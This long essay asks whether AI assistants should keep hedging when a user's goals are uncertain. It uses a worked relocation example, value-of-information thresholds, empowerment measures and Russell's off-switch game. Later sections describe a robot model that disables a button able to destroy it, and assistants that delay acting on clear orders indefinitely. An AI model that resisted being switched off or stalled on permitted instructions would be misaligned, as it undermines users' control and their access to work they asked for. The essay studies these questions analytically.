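# Whether lasting uncertainty and changing preferences justify indefinite hedging by AI assistants

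## What it means for an assistant to hedge

An AI assistant, such as a program that answers letters and books travel or a robot arm that helps someone eat, can infer a person's goals only from what she says and does, so it always runs some risk of serving the wrong one. It can commit, taking the action that best serves one goal at some cost to the others, or it can hedge, holding back so that several possible goals stay achievable. Decision theorists, roboticists and AI safety researchers have all studied this choice, and they disagree about how long the hedging should last.

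Take a woman who tells her assistant to accept a job in Leeds and to end the lease on her present flat. That instruction is her stated intent. From the instruction and everything else it has on her, the assistant puts the probability that she really wants this at p = 0.95. The other 5% goes to the possibility that she wants to stay where she is. In arbitrary units, the outcomes are worth this much to her:

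| | She wants to move | She wants to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the job, end the lease | 100 | −100 |
| Decline the job, keep the lease | −100 | 100 |

Acting on the wrong aim therefore loses L = 200 compared with acting on the right one, whichever aim is right. The assistant can also put off both letters, which loses c = 5 a week in rent and the employer's goodwill. Each week there is a one-in-four chance (q = 0.25) that decisive evidence turns up. For example, she might put down a deposit on a flat in Leeds, or tell her sister that she only said yes to please their father.

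The figures are invented and based on the assumptions that the employer will wait indefinitely and that she can never undo either choice. The first assumption makes waiting look better than it usually is. The second, which rules out getting her lease back, makes a mistake look worse.

### Asking, waiting, compromising, and committing with room for correction

The assistant has four options short of sending both letters and closing the file. They have quite different downsides, though it is easy to lump them together as "caution".

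The assistant can ask her, which takes a minute of her attention and, if she is reachable, brings an answer the same day. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines the value of a question as the reward the assistant can expect from acting once it has the answer, minus the burden of asking. The paper includes a proof that, if the assistant considers enough candidate actions, the value of asking before subtracting that burden is always at least as high as the value of acting at once. An assistant that ignored the burden would therefore never have a reason to prefer acting to asking. In the Leeds case, her instruction is already a partial answer, so "are you sure?" may only get a "yes" that leaves p about where it was.

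The assistant can wait for evidence without needing anything from her. It keeps both letters in the drawer, pays c, and watches for the evidence. The evidence may arrive in the first week, but about one time in ten it will still not have arrived after eight weeks.

A compromise action partly serves several possible goals without fully serving any of them. For example, she could take the job and commute from her current flat. Unlike waiting, a compromise can be permanent, and the assistant may learn nothing from it. The idea is already used in shared autonomy, where a person and a machine control a robot together. Most earlier methods in that field gave no help until they had predicted a single goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) instead starts from the observation that some movements, such as moving toward several objects at once, are useful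 even when confidence in any one goal is low.

Whether a compromise is worth making depends on how much of each goal it gives up. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that makes office supplies for someone whose preferences it does not know. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she gives paperclips a weight of θ, between 0 and 1, and staples a weight of 1 − θ, these options are worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50 to her. The robot does best by acting on its average estimate of θ, so it should make 50 of each only when that average is between 4/9 and 5/9. Below that range it should make only staples, and above it only paperclips.

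Lastly, the assistant can commit while staying correctable. It first checks that the landlord would let her withdraw the notice within a week, then accepts the job, gives notice on the flat, and tells her at once what it has done. This is still committing, since it serves one aim and sets back the other, but she can easily undo the action if it proves wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* values such an action as its immediate reward plus what the assistant can expect to gain by acting again after the user's correction. Acting therefore also gives the assistant information. With a landlord that flexible, L would fall from 200 to roughly the inconvenience of an awkward phone call.

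### Where the doubt comes from

The same 5% calls for different treatment depending on what lies behind it.

The instruction may be ambiguous. "End my lease" could mean today or on the day the new job starts, and if she rents a garage as well as a flat, it could refer to either lease. She knows which she meant, so asking her will usually clear this up.

The assistant may also have the wrong model of the user. If she goes quiet after giving an instruction, an assistant that thinks she is decisive will take the matter as closed, while one that thinks she avoids arguments will take her silence as a sign of regret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the general point formally. How the assistant's belief changes depends both on what she did and on the whole rule that the assistant assumes connects her aims to her behaviour.

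In simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be, which is one part of that rule. The robot learned nothing from watching if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, it could not tell many different aims apart, because they all led to the same path. It did best when it expected something in between.

A person may also not yet know her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models someone who discovers what she likes only by trying things, while the robot sees what she tries but not how much she enjoys it. The paper points out that methods which assume near-optimal choices can fail in such cases. More observation may not correct a wrong model, because an assistant that misinterprets her choices can become steadily more confident in the wrong goal.

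She may also actually change her mind. If she wants Leeds in April but by September wants to be home, an assistant that read her correctly in April made no error. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that such changes are ordinary. People often value an option more once they have chosen it, mostly when their preference was initially weak or uncertain. They also plan to be patient, then reverse as the choice approaches.

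Kanwal and Tran add that asking people for a preference helps to form it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. The same woman might well give different replies to "Shall I give up your flat?" and "Shall I take the Leeds job?" in the same week.

This sort of preference change is not included in p. The 0.95 measures confidence in what she wants now, and evidence about her present aim cannot rule out that she will want something else next year.

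### Why some doubt always remains

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. It multiplies the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is under one aim than under the other. At p = 0.95, the odds that she wants to move are 19 to 1. Now she asks the assistant to renew her membership at the gym near her old flat. If people who want to stay do this four times as often as people who want to leave, the odds drop to 19 to 4, and the assistant's confidence drops to about 0.83. If she had instead asked for quotes from removal firms, and people who want to leave did that four times as often as people who want to stay, the odds would have risen to 76 to 1, or about 0.987.

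A second sign of equal strength would bring the odds to 304 to 1 and a third to 1,216 to 1. Confidence creeps up toward 1 and at no step gets there. In symbols, if the evidence has probability a when she wants to move and b when she wants to stay, the new confidence is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If p is strictly between 0 and 1 and both a and b are above zero, p′ is also strictly between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if b = 0, meaning the evidence could not have occurred had she wanted to stay. Human behaviour hardly ever provides such evidence, because people misspeak, joke, give in to pressure and press the wrong button. Residual uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains after the assistant has used all its evidence. The "decisive" evidence in the Leeds example is therefore an idealisation. It makes b so small that the remaining doubt no longer affects any choice.

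Likewise, if the assistant gives an aim a probability of zero, perhaps because its designers never thought of it, nothing she does can raise that probability. For example, she might want the Leeds offer only to negotiate a pay rise in her current job, an aim that isn't in the table. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways goal inference fails: a wrong set of candidate goals and a wrong model of the person.

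Some uncertainty about a person's goals would remain however long an assistant watched them. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) split the uncertainty that remains after complete observation into two parts. One arises when different goals produce the same behaviour, the other when different behaviours lead to outcomes that look alike. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, they note, observation can reveal at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. For example, a woman who wants to move to Leeds and a woman who is moving there to please her father may behave identically until the moving van arrives.

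### Sharing her goal, or enlarging her options

Researchers have built two rather different formal models of a helpful assistant, and they part over what to do with this leftover doubt.

In an assistance game, the assistant shares the person's goal but does not know what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as beginning with a random draw of a starting situation and a goal, θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the probabilities used in the draw. At each step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The assistant therefore gains exactly when the person gets what they want, and it has a reason to learn their goal only because learning helps it serve them.

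The assistant needs only the current situation and its current belief about θ to play the game optimally, not the rest of the history. In the version where it first learns and then works alone, its best policy in the second phase is to maximise reward for the average θ in its belief, however uncertain it still is. It holds back only when doing so raises the expected reward, not merely because it is in doubt.

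The model assumes that θ is static, so it does not cover a real change of mind. For years, it was also limited to small problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used around ten possible aims or fewer, while the paper's own environment has about 10^400.

Empowerment makes no reference to aims at all. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, and it can serve as an objective for assistants that do not infer goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. For an assistant that empowers someone else, the actions are hers and the output is the later state of the world:

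E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the present situation, A her actions and S′ the state that follows. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about that state, and the maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that this maximum is used to score the situation, not to predict what she will do. When outcomes follow reliably from actions, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes she can bring about, so two outcomes give one bit and eight give three.

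In the Leeds example, counting only where she ends up living, her empowerment is one bit while both letters are in the drawer, because she can still reach either city. Once the assistant has sent them, she can reach only one, and the score is zero. This comparison does not depend on p, so it is the same at 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9999, and it will be the same next week. It does not depend on L either, and c matters only if incurring it eventually reduces what she is able to do. In a table comparing measures of power, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list the "goal variable" for empowerment as "none". Evidence that would lead a player in an assistance game to act does not affect the score, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment has no built-in point at which it has learned enough to stop preserving options.

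Maximizing a person's empowerment may not even preserve the options she cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals and three time steps. The robot can either let the person reach any of the goals, or block them all and give her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she wants. The switchboard scores 9 bits of empowerment, while letting her reach any goal scores about 3.7. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which favours empowerment as an objective, acknowledges the problem with an everyday example. A family that has a child can take far fewer kinds of holiday, but most people would not want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

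Such an assistant would still act. If going to Leeds gave her more options than it took away, an empowerment maximizer would send her there whether or not she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that an assistant which discounts future channel capacity would obey an order right away. But when an assistant of this kind stops, it does so because of the number and timing of her options, and it would stop even if it had learned nothing about her. Designers can also add empowerment to an ordinary reward, as Du and colleagues do, and the weight they give it then determines how much the assistant holds back.

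Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with a measure of how capable a person is of attaining each of a wide range of possible goals. Their robot forms no belief about which goal the person has. It sometimes asks for confirmation before an irreversible act, partly because delay leaves her in charge for longer, but it eventually obeys because she could never attain the goal otherwise. In one worked case, with a person who errs one time in ten and very mild discounting, the best rule is to act on an order after a single confirmation. Preserving options therefore need not mean delaying indefinitely, provided the objective counts goals she can actually reach. They also sketch a middle ground in which the robot weights the possible goals by how likely it believes each one is, and updates that belief as it watches her.

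There are three positions on what an assistant should do when it is fairly sure but not certain, as in the Leeds case. Some hold that it should keep the user's options open indefinitely, because doubt never disappears and people revise their aims. Others reply that delay soon does more harm than hedging against the remaining doubt prevents. They think the assistant should act once its confidence passes a commitment threshold, the level above which committing is expected to do better than hedging. A third group holds that the user has said clearly what she wants done, and that this settles the matter whatever probability the assistant would assign to it.

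## The case for keeping options open without end

People who want an assistant to preserve options indefinitely can draw on four bodies of work: the economic theory of choosing between menus, the economics of irreversible decisions, Stuart Russell's account of machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and a proposal to make human power the assistant's objective. Most of this work was written for other purposes, and some of it supports much less than endless hedging.

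### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

In the textbook theory of choice, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it. A diner who is going to order fish gains nothing when the restaurant adds lamb. The economist Tjalling Koopmans doubted that this holds when people choose now and consume later. He circulated his paper *On Flexibility of Future Preference* in 1962 and published it in 1964. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, describes the paper as an attempt to formalise "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". The flexibility might be between different goods at one time, or between different ways of spreading the same goods over time.

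Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what such a preference amounts to. He assumes that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and he allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. He also needs a consistency condition: if adding certain dishes to a menu gains the diner nothing, adding them to a larger menu gains her nothing either. Someone who chooses between menus in this way behaves as if she had a list of moods she might be in later. She finds the best dish on the menu for each mood and adds up the results:

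V(M) = Σ max u(x, s).

The sum is over the moods s, the maximum is over the dishes x on the menu M, and u already includes each mood's weight.

Suppose a user must book a restaurant this morning and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will want fish tonight and a 40% chance that she will want lamb. The dish she wants is worth 10 points to her and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only fish has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, one that serves only lamb has 6.4, and one that serves both has 10. It is rational for her to pay up to the equivalent of 2.4 points extra for the longer menu, even though she will eat only one dish and can already guess which. An assistant that books the fish restaurant because she will probably want fish gives up 2.4 points of expected value.

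This reasoning also applies to wants that nobody has thought of. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. She never has to write down the list of moods, because it is only a way of describing her choices. If she regularly pays more for refundable tickets, she shows how little she trusts her own forecasts, and an assistant can act on that without guessing what might come up. This partly addresses the problem of the missing hypothesis, as with the woman who wants the Leeds offer only as a bargaining chip.

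The theory also limits the value of flexibility. A dish that is not the best choice in any mood adds nothing to V, whereas empowerment as channel capacity would count it as one more reachable outcome. The menu's value comes entirely from the meal she eventually orders, so a menu she can never order from is worth nothing. In Kreps's original model a larger menu never does harm, but Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer to limit their own options in some contingencies, like a smoker who would rather not have cigarettes in the house.

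Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, show that when people's choices are consistent over time, the set that bounds their potential tastes can shrink but cannot grow. This suggests that flexibility becomes less valuable with time, though the result also allows the set to stay the same size forever.

*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* describes someone who is uncertain about her taste in every period. In one version, her beliefs about future tastes never change, and in another they depend on her present taste. In both, she can go on valuing flexibility for as long as she lives. This is probably the best support that economic theory offers for caring about options permanently. But the paper is about dividing money between consumption and savings, and the person in it keeps some money in reserve while still consuming as she goes along.

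### Irreversible choices and information still to come

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it as wilderness. A planner who waits can still develop the land later, but development cannot be undone. They found that if more information is on its way, development is justified only when its average benefits exceed its average costs by some margin, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly found that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average and then picks the best plan will take irreversible steps too often.

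The Leeds example shows how planning with averages can undervalue waiting. Suppose the assistant can send the two letters this week or next week, but no later. If it is only 80% confident that she wants to move, sending them now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A planner who works with averages expects the same 60 next week, minus c = 5 for the delay, or 55, and so sends them now. But decisive evidence has a one-in-four chance of arriving during the week, which would let the assistant choose correctly and get 100. Waiting is therefore worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 − 5 = 65.

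| | p = 0.80, q = 0.25 | p = 0.95, q = 0.25 | p = 0.95, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letters now | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait a week, going by averages | 55 | 85 | 85 |
| Wait a week, counting the evidence | 65 | 87.5 | 95 |

The averages understate the value of waiting by q(1 − p)L, which is the chance of learning something times the chance that it changes the decision times what the change saves. At the original 95% confidence this is 2.5 points, less than the 5 points lost by waiting a week. If the evidence were certain to arrive within the week, it would be 10, and the assistant should wait even though it is 95% sure. This favours patience because people often know that something informative is coming, such as a second visit to Leeds or a medical result, and an assistant that acts the day before has made an avoidable mistake.

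The same formula shows that this argument cannot justify permanent delay. If q is zero, the correction is zero, and each week of waiting loses c. The gain comes from learning something and then acting on it. Arrow and Fisher's planner also had one safe choice, because the wilderness would still be there next year, but an assistant often has none. An employer who hears nothing will eventually hire someone else, which makes waiting irreversible too.

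### Russell's argument from uncertainty

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, bases his approach to AI safety on uncertainty about human preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

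His main example is a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book a hotel for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. The average is +10, so booking straight away is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But Robbie can also propose the booking and give Harriet the chance to switch it off. The booking has a 40% chance of being bad for her, in which case she stops it and the result is 0. It has a 60% chance of being good, with an average value of 30, so leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

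In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and his co-authors work out when this holds in general. If U is the value of the action to her, and she knows whether it is positive, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left-hand side is the value of letting her decide. The right-hand side is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or giving up. Letting her decide is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, and the advantage disappears once that uncertainty is gone.

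Russell concludes that a machine uncertain about human preferences has a positive reason to let people switch it off, but only while it stays uncertain. He expects it to ask permission and act cautiously where it does not know what people want, but he does not conclude that it should hold back until the uncertainty is gone. When he adds a penalty for interrupting Harriet, the human in his example, her robot Robbie acts without asking if it is nearly sure of her preferences. The larger the penalty, the more uncertain Robbie must be before it asks. Russell considers this the right behaviour, and accepts that Robbie will sometimes do things Harriet dislikes as a result.

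In the Leeds case, if her answer would settle the matter, asking would raise the expected outcome from 90 to 100, so it is worth ten points minus the burden of the question. An assistant following Russell's approach might well ask her once, send the letters, and then let her call off the move for as long as the landlord allows. It would still be uncertain after sending them, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to leave her able to stop it. "The machine should always wait" doesn't follow from "the machine should always remain uncertain" without a further premise, and I don't think Russell supplies one.

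### Power as the steadier target

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives a reason to care about options whatever the assistant learns. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost all long-term goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining money, health and knowledge. He argues that the further ahead someone plans, the more the best plans for different goals coincide. In his view, a far-sighted assistant can therefore make people more able to act without needing a detailed model of anyone's values.

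He also claims that the values that depart most from the pursuit of power are the least robust and the most likely to drift as people change, including through changes as large as leaving biology behind. An assistant with those values built in could lock people into something they would later reject, while the power to act would remain useful to them whatever they came to want.

In the Leeds example, savings and good health would help the woman in either city, so an assistant that helped her build them up would serve her well even if her plans changed completely in ten years. The two letters are a harder case, because she cannot live in both places and the plans no longer call for the same steps.

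Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the post. He accepts that the values Cannell has in mind might drift, but says those same values determine what sort of future people get, such as a varied society or a universe filled with only pleasure or only paperclips. People care a great deal about how such values change. They would want new values to grow out of the old ones, and would object to an AI deleting their values or replacing them at random.

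Byrnes also could not see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish help from manipulation. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, which is good, or spend Monday brainwashing her into being hungrier for power, which is bad. Either way, she has more resources from Tuesday onwards. He expects such an objective to favor people accumulating resources without ever spending them.

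Cannell replies that human values themselves evolved under selection for something simple, reproductive success. Future people will still be agents with many different aims, so he expects their society to be varied and to continue today's cultural evolution. On brainwashing, he says an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. He largely concedes the objection about spending, since planning for the long term does favour saving, and this is why his title includes "almost". He suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

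The reply on drift is the weakest of these. Cannell predicts a varied future, but Byrnes asked whether the future would contain what people care about, and a varied one might not. The reply on brainwashing depends on what happens to be most effective, and Cannell himself expects that human minds could eventually become the limit on human power, at which point the AI would seek to change them. The concession about using options matters most for hedging. If an assistant relies on learned values to decide when a user should use her options, it is inferring her goals again, with the same doubt. Without those values, it may never let her use them. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, a lander hovers instead of landing when its assistant puts too much weight on empowerment.

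### A measure that counts only usable options

Like Cannell, Heitzig and Potham want an assistant that need not know anyone's actual goal, but they try to avoid the oddities of channel capacity. They reject goal inference because people's goals change and because behaviour does not reveal them uniquely. They take the first reason very far in the earlier version of their proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), where the robot plans as if a person's goal could be redrawn at random at every step.

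The 2026 measure starts with single goals. A goal is a set of situations that the person might want to be in. Her capability for that goal, C, is 1 if she is already there. Otherwise it is the capability she can expect to have at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that she will attain the goal, marked down for delay. Her individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals she might have:

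I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, makes reliable options count for more. The paper argues that 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, her power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The probabilities in C depend on what the assistant will do, and this changes the verdict on endless waiting. Suppose there are only two goals, living in Leeds and living in the present flat. If the assistant will promptly carry out whichever order she gives, both capabilities are close to 1 and she has close to one bit of power. If it will keep the letters in the drawer for ever, her capability for Leeds is 0, because an option the assistant will never let her use adds nothing. Her power is then log₂(1 + 0) = 0, no more than if it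 had already sent the letters.

The full objective combines the power of everyone affected and gives most weight to those who have least. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, no gain to one other person with at least as much power can make up for taking away someone's last either-or choice. The objective then combines power over time and penalises swings and uncertainty. The robot favours actions with higher scores but does not always take the top one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

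This leads to some sensible behaviour. The robot limits how many options it offers, since people make more mistakes when they choose from long lists. For a person whose choices are moderately reliable (2 on the paper's scale), the best menu has about six items. The robot also commits in advance to responding to orders in particular ways, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do.

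The same measure leads the robot to request confirmation once when a person errs one time in ten. Under the 2026 formula with γ = 0.99, her capability for each of two goals is 0.891 if the robot acts on her first order, 0.964 if it waits for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it waits for two. The 2025 paper reports two requests for the same error rate and discounting. More errors do not always lead to more requests, because someone who errs often will also fail to confirm orders she meant.

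Heitzig and Potham say that the robot will "eventually obey", but their calculations are for a robot that cares only about a human's present power. Her power drops once the robot has carried out an irreversible order, so a robot that also counts her later power has more reason to delay. The 2025 paper predicts that more patient robots ask more often. The 2026 proof does not cover such a robot, so it sets no limit on how long the delay might last.

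### When she wants to use an option up

The measure is hardest to accept when someone wants to do something that will leave her with less power afterwards. Heitzig and Potham discuss a person who could harm herself with something the robot can provide. Having the means would increase her power now, but using them would reduce it later. They expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot will provide the means only if it believes she will most probably not harm herself. By the same reasoning, a robot might help a woman keep the freedom to give her savings to her children, provided it thinks she is unlikely to do so.

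They analyse a similar case formally. A robot that helps a person can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it enables the pause button and disables the other, since destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. In one simulation, she has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button on only if the chance that she will press it at any given step is below about one in eleven.

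If a person reached for the off switch, Russell's machine would treat that as evidence that she is better off without the machine. This robot forms no beliefs about her actual goal, so it cannot conclude from this that she wants it gone, which is a serious drawback of not inferring goals. Both approaches start from doubt about what people want, but they differ on whether a person should be able to switch the machine off for good.

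The experimental evidence does not help much here. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a simulated human from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. But opening a door gives her new options and takes none away, so an assistant that preserves options and one that serves her goal would act the same way in this test.

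### A permanent weight or a permanent delay

The case for always giving options some weight is good. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* shows how a person can coherently value flexibility in every period, as long as she is still uncertain about her future tastes, and Cannell is right that general resources are useful for many different goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a modest way to build this into an assistant, which would pursue its user's aims only through actions that do not reduce people's combined power in the long run.

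Any value placed on keeping options open still has to be weighed against everything else. In the Leeds example, an assistant that knew for certain what she wants now would get 100 points, and one that commits today can expect 90. Doubt about her present aim can therefore justify losing at most ten points to delay, which is two weeks if each week loses five points (c = 5). A possible change of mind could justify a longer delay, but only if the change were large and likely enough to outweigh the points lost by continuing to wait.

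The case for permanent delay is much weaker. Arrow, Fisher and Henry justify waiting while useful information is expected. Russell's argument supports keeping the off switch working after the letters have been sent. An assistant would have reason to hold back indefinitely only if its objective valued power alone, and then only where acting closes more options than it opens. Cannell himself would combine that objective with learned values. Heitzig and Potham's robot comes closest to holding back indefinitely in the self-harm and destroy-button cases, where a person may keep an option for as long as she is unlikely to use it.

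## The case for acting on a stated aim early

People who want an assistant to act early can accept most of Russell's argument. They agree that some doubt about a person's aims always remains, and that she should always be able to stop the assistant. But they think an assistant should wait only if what it expects to learn would help her more than the delay would hurt her, and in the Leeds example it wouldn't.

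### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to calculate this for someone who can run an experiment before choosing. For each possible result, she finds the best action given that result. She then averages the values of these actions, weighting each by how likely the result is. The experiment is worth running if this average, minus the cost of the experiment, exceeds the value of the best action she could take without it.

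Information that could not change the action is therefore worth nothing. Suppose the assistant has to accept or decline the Leeds job tonight, and could first check whether the woman has renewed her old gym membership. If she has, its confidence that she wants to move drops from 0.95 to about 0.83. If she hasn't, its confidence rises slightly. Accepting is the better choice either way, so the check isn't worth making. To reverse the decision, the evidence would have to be more than 19 times as likely if she wanted to stay as if she wanted to go.

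In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard set an upper limit on the value of any evidence by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals the truth at once. In the Leeds case, that limit is the chance of being wrong (1 − p) times the loss from being wrong (L), or ten points.

The method requires measuring the losses from further learning and the benefit of a better decision in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. He can measure both the decision and further testing in patients cured, since testing affects how many patients in the trial are cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, he can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be for him to choose it anyway. The points in the Leeds example similarly put rent, an employer's goodwill and living in the wrong city on one scale. Anyone who thinks these cannot be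 compared will not accept the calculation that follows.

### Solving the Leeds example

As before, if the assistant sends both letters today, the expected outcome is

100 − (1 − p)L = 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 90.

Alternatively, it can wait for decisive evidence, however long that takes, and then choose correctly. Call the expected cost of the wait W. The assistant pays c for the first week, and with probability 1 − q it is then back where it started, so W = c + (1 − q)W. This gives W = c/q. With a one-in-four chance each week, the wait lasts four weeks on average and costs 20 points, so the expected outcome is

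100 − c/q = 100 − 5/0.25 = 80.

The assistant should send the letters. The two plans are equally good when (1 − p)L = c/q, and solving for p gives the commitment threshold:

p* = 1 − c/(qL) = 1 − 5/(0.25 × 200) = 0.90.

The table shows that waiting a few weeks, then sending the letters if nothing has turned up, never beats both of the simpler plans.

| | p = 0.80 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
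| Send the letters now | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Wait up to one week, then send them | 65 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Wait up to four weeks, then send them | 73.7 | 80 | 83.2 |
| Wait until decisive evidence arrives | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A week without evidence leaves p, q, c and L unchanged, so the assistant faces the same choice the next week. Waiting a second week is therefore worthwhile if and only if waiting the first was. This assumes that evidence is equally likely to arrive whichever aim is right. If a woman who wanted to stay would probably have said something by now, a week of silence would raise p.

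The threshold depends only on the ratio c/(qL). Doubling the weekly harm from delay (c) to 10 lowers the threshold to 0.80, and so does halving either the chance of evidence (q) or the loss from a mistake (L). Halving c, or doubling either q or L, raises it to 0.95, where an assistant that is 95% confident could equally well wait or act. An assistant should therefore be more patient when evidence is more likely to arrive soon or a mistake would do more damage, and less patient when delay does more harm. Most real evidence is not decisive, so waiting for it helps less and the threshold is even lower.

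The formula does not apply below 0.5, where the assistant should act on the other aim. It also does not cover the case where no evidence will ever come (q = 0), because the assistant would then wait forever.

An assistant can act at 95% confidence because waiting to remove the last 5% of doubt would lose 20 points, while acting despite it loses an average of ten. If 100 women give this instruction and 95 mean it, acting at once gives those 95 women 100 points each and the other five −100 each, for a total of 9,000. Waiting gives each woman 80 on average, for a total of 8,000. Waiting would save five women from a bad mistake, but the other 95 would each lose about a month of rent and goodwill. It is reasonable to be uneasy about those five, and anyone who thinks their mistake is worse than its score in the table should use a larger L, which raises the threshold.

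### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) brought this way of thinking to the design of software assistants. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, presents it to students as the foundational framework for programs that act without being told to.

Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, built his account around LookOut, a program that worked alongside Outlook's mail and calendar. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in a draft appointment for her to correct.

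He begins with four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Each outcome has a value to her. Acting is better once the probability that she wants the help passes a threshold, which equals the harm of unwanted help divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help. In the Leeds case, if the assistant can only accept or decline the job, the harm and the benefit are both 200 and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.90 only because the assistant can also wait and learn something.

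Horvitz then adds the option of asking. An unwanted question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but if she wants the help, being asked first is worse than just getting it. This creates two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

Suppose a question to the woman in the Leeds example would settle the matter, but we deduct four points for bothering her. Asking is then worth 96 points, and sending the letters without asking is better only if the assistant is more than 98% sure. At 95% it should ask. But suppose she answers most such questions with an automatic "yes", so her answer has only a one-in-four chance of revealing what she wants. Asking then gains an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points, which is less than the four deducted for bother, so the assistant should send the letters. The case for early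 action is therefore compatible with asking questions, as long as the answers are likely to be informative.

These thresholds depend on the situation. LookOut should act at a lower probability when she is in a hurry, because failing to help is then a bigger problem for her. If she is deep in another task, an interruption is more disruptive, so it should wait for a higher probability. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time to read long messages before the program offered to help, and he built that delay into it.

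When LookOut could not work out which day a message referred to, it could still help by opening the calendar to the right week and leaving the rest to the user. This is a good compromise action, in the sense used earlier, because it saves her some work whichever day she had in mind. Horvitz's evidence is weaker than his reasoning, because he gives timing data from several users but does not measure whether the thresholds made people better off.

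### Asking only while it pays

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to assistants built on large language models. After each answer from the user, their assistant decides whether to ask another question or commit.

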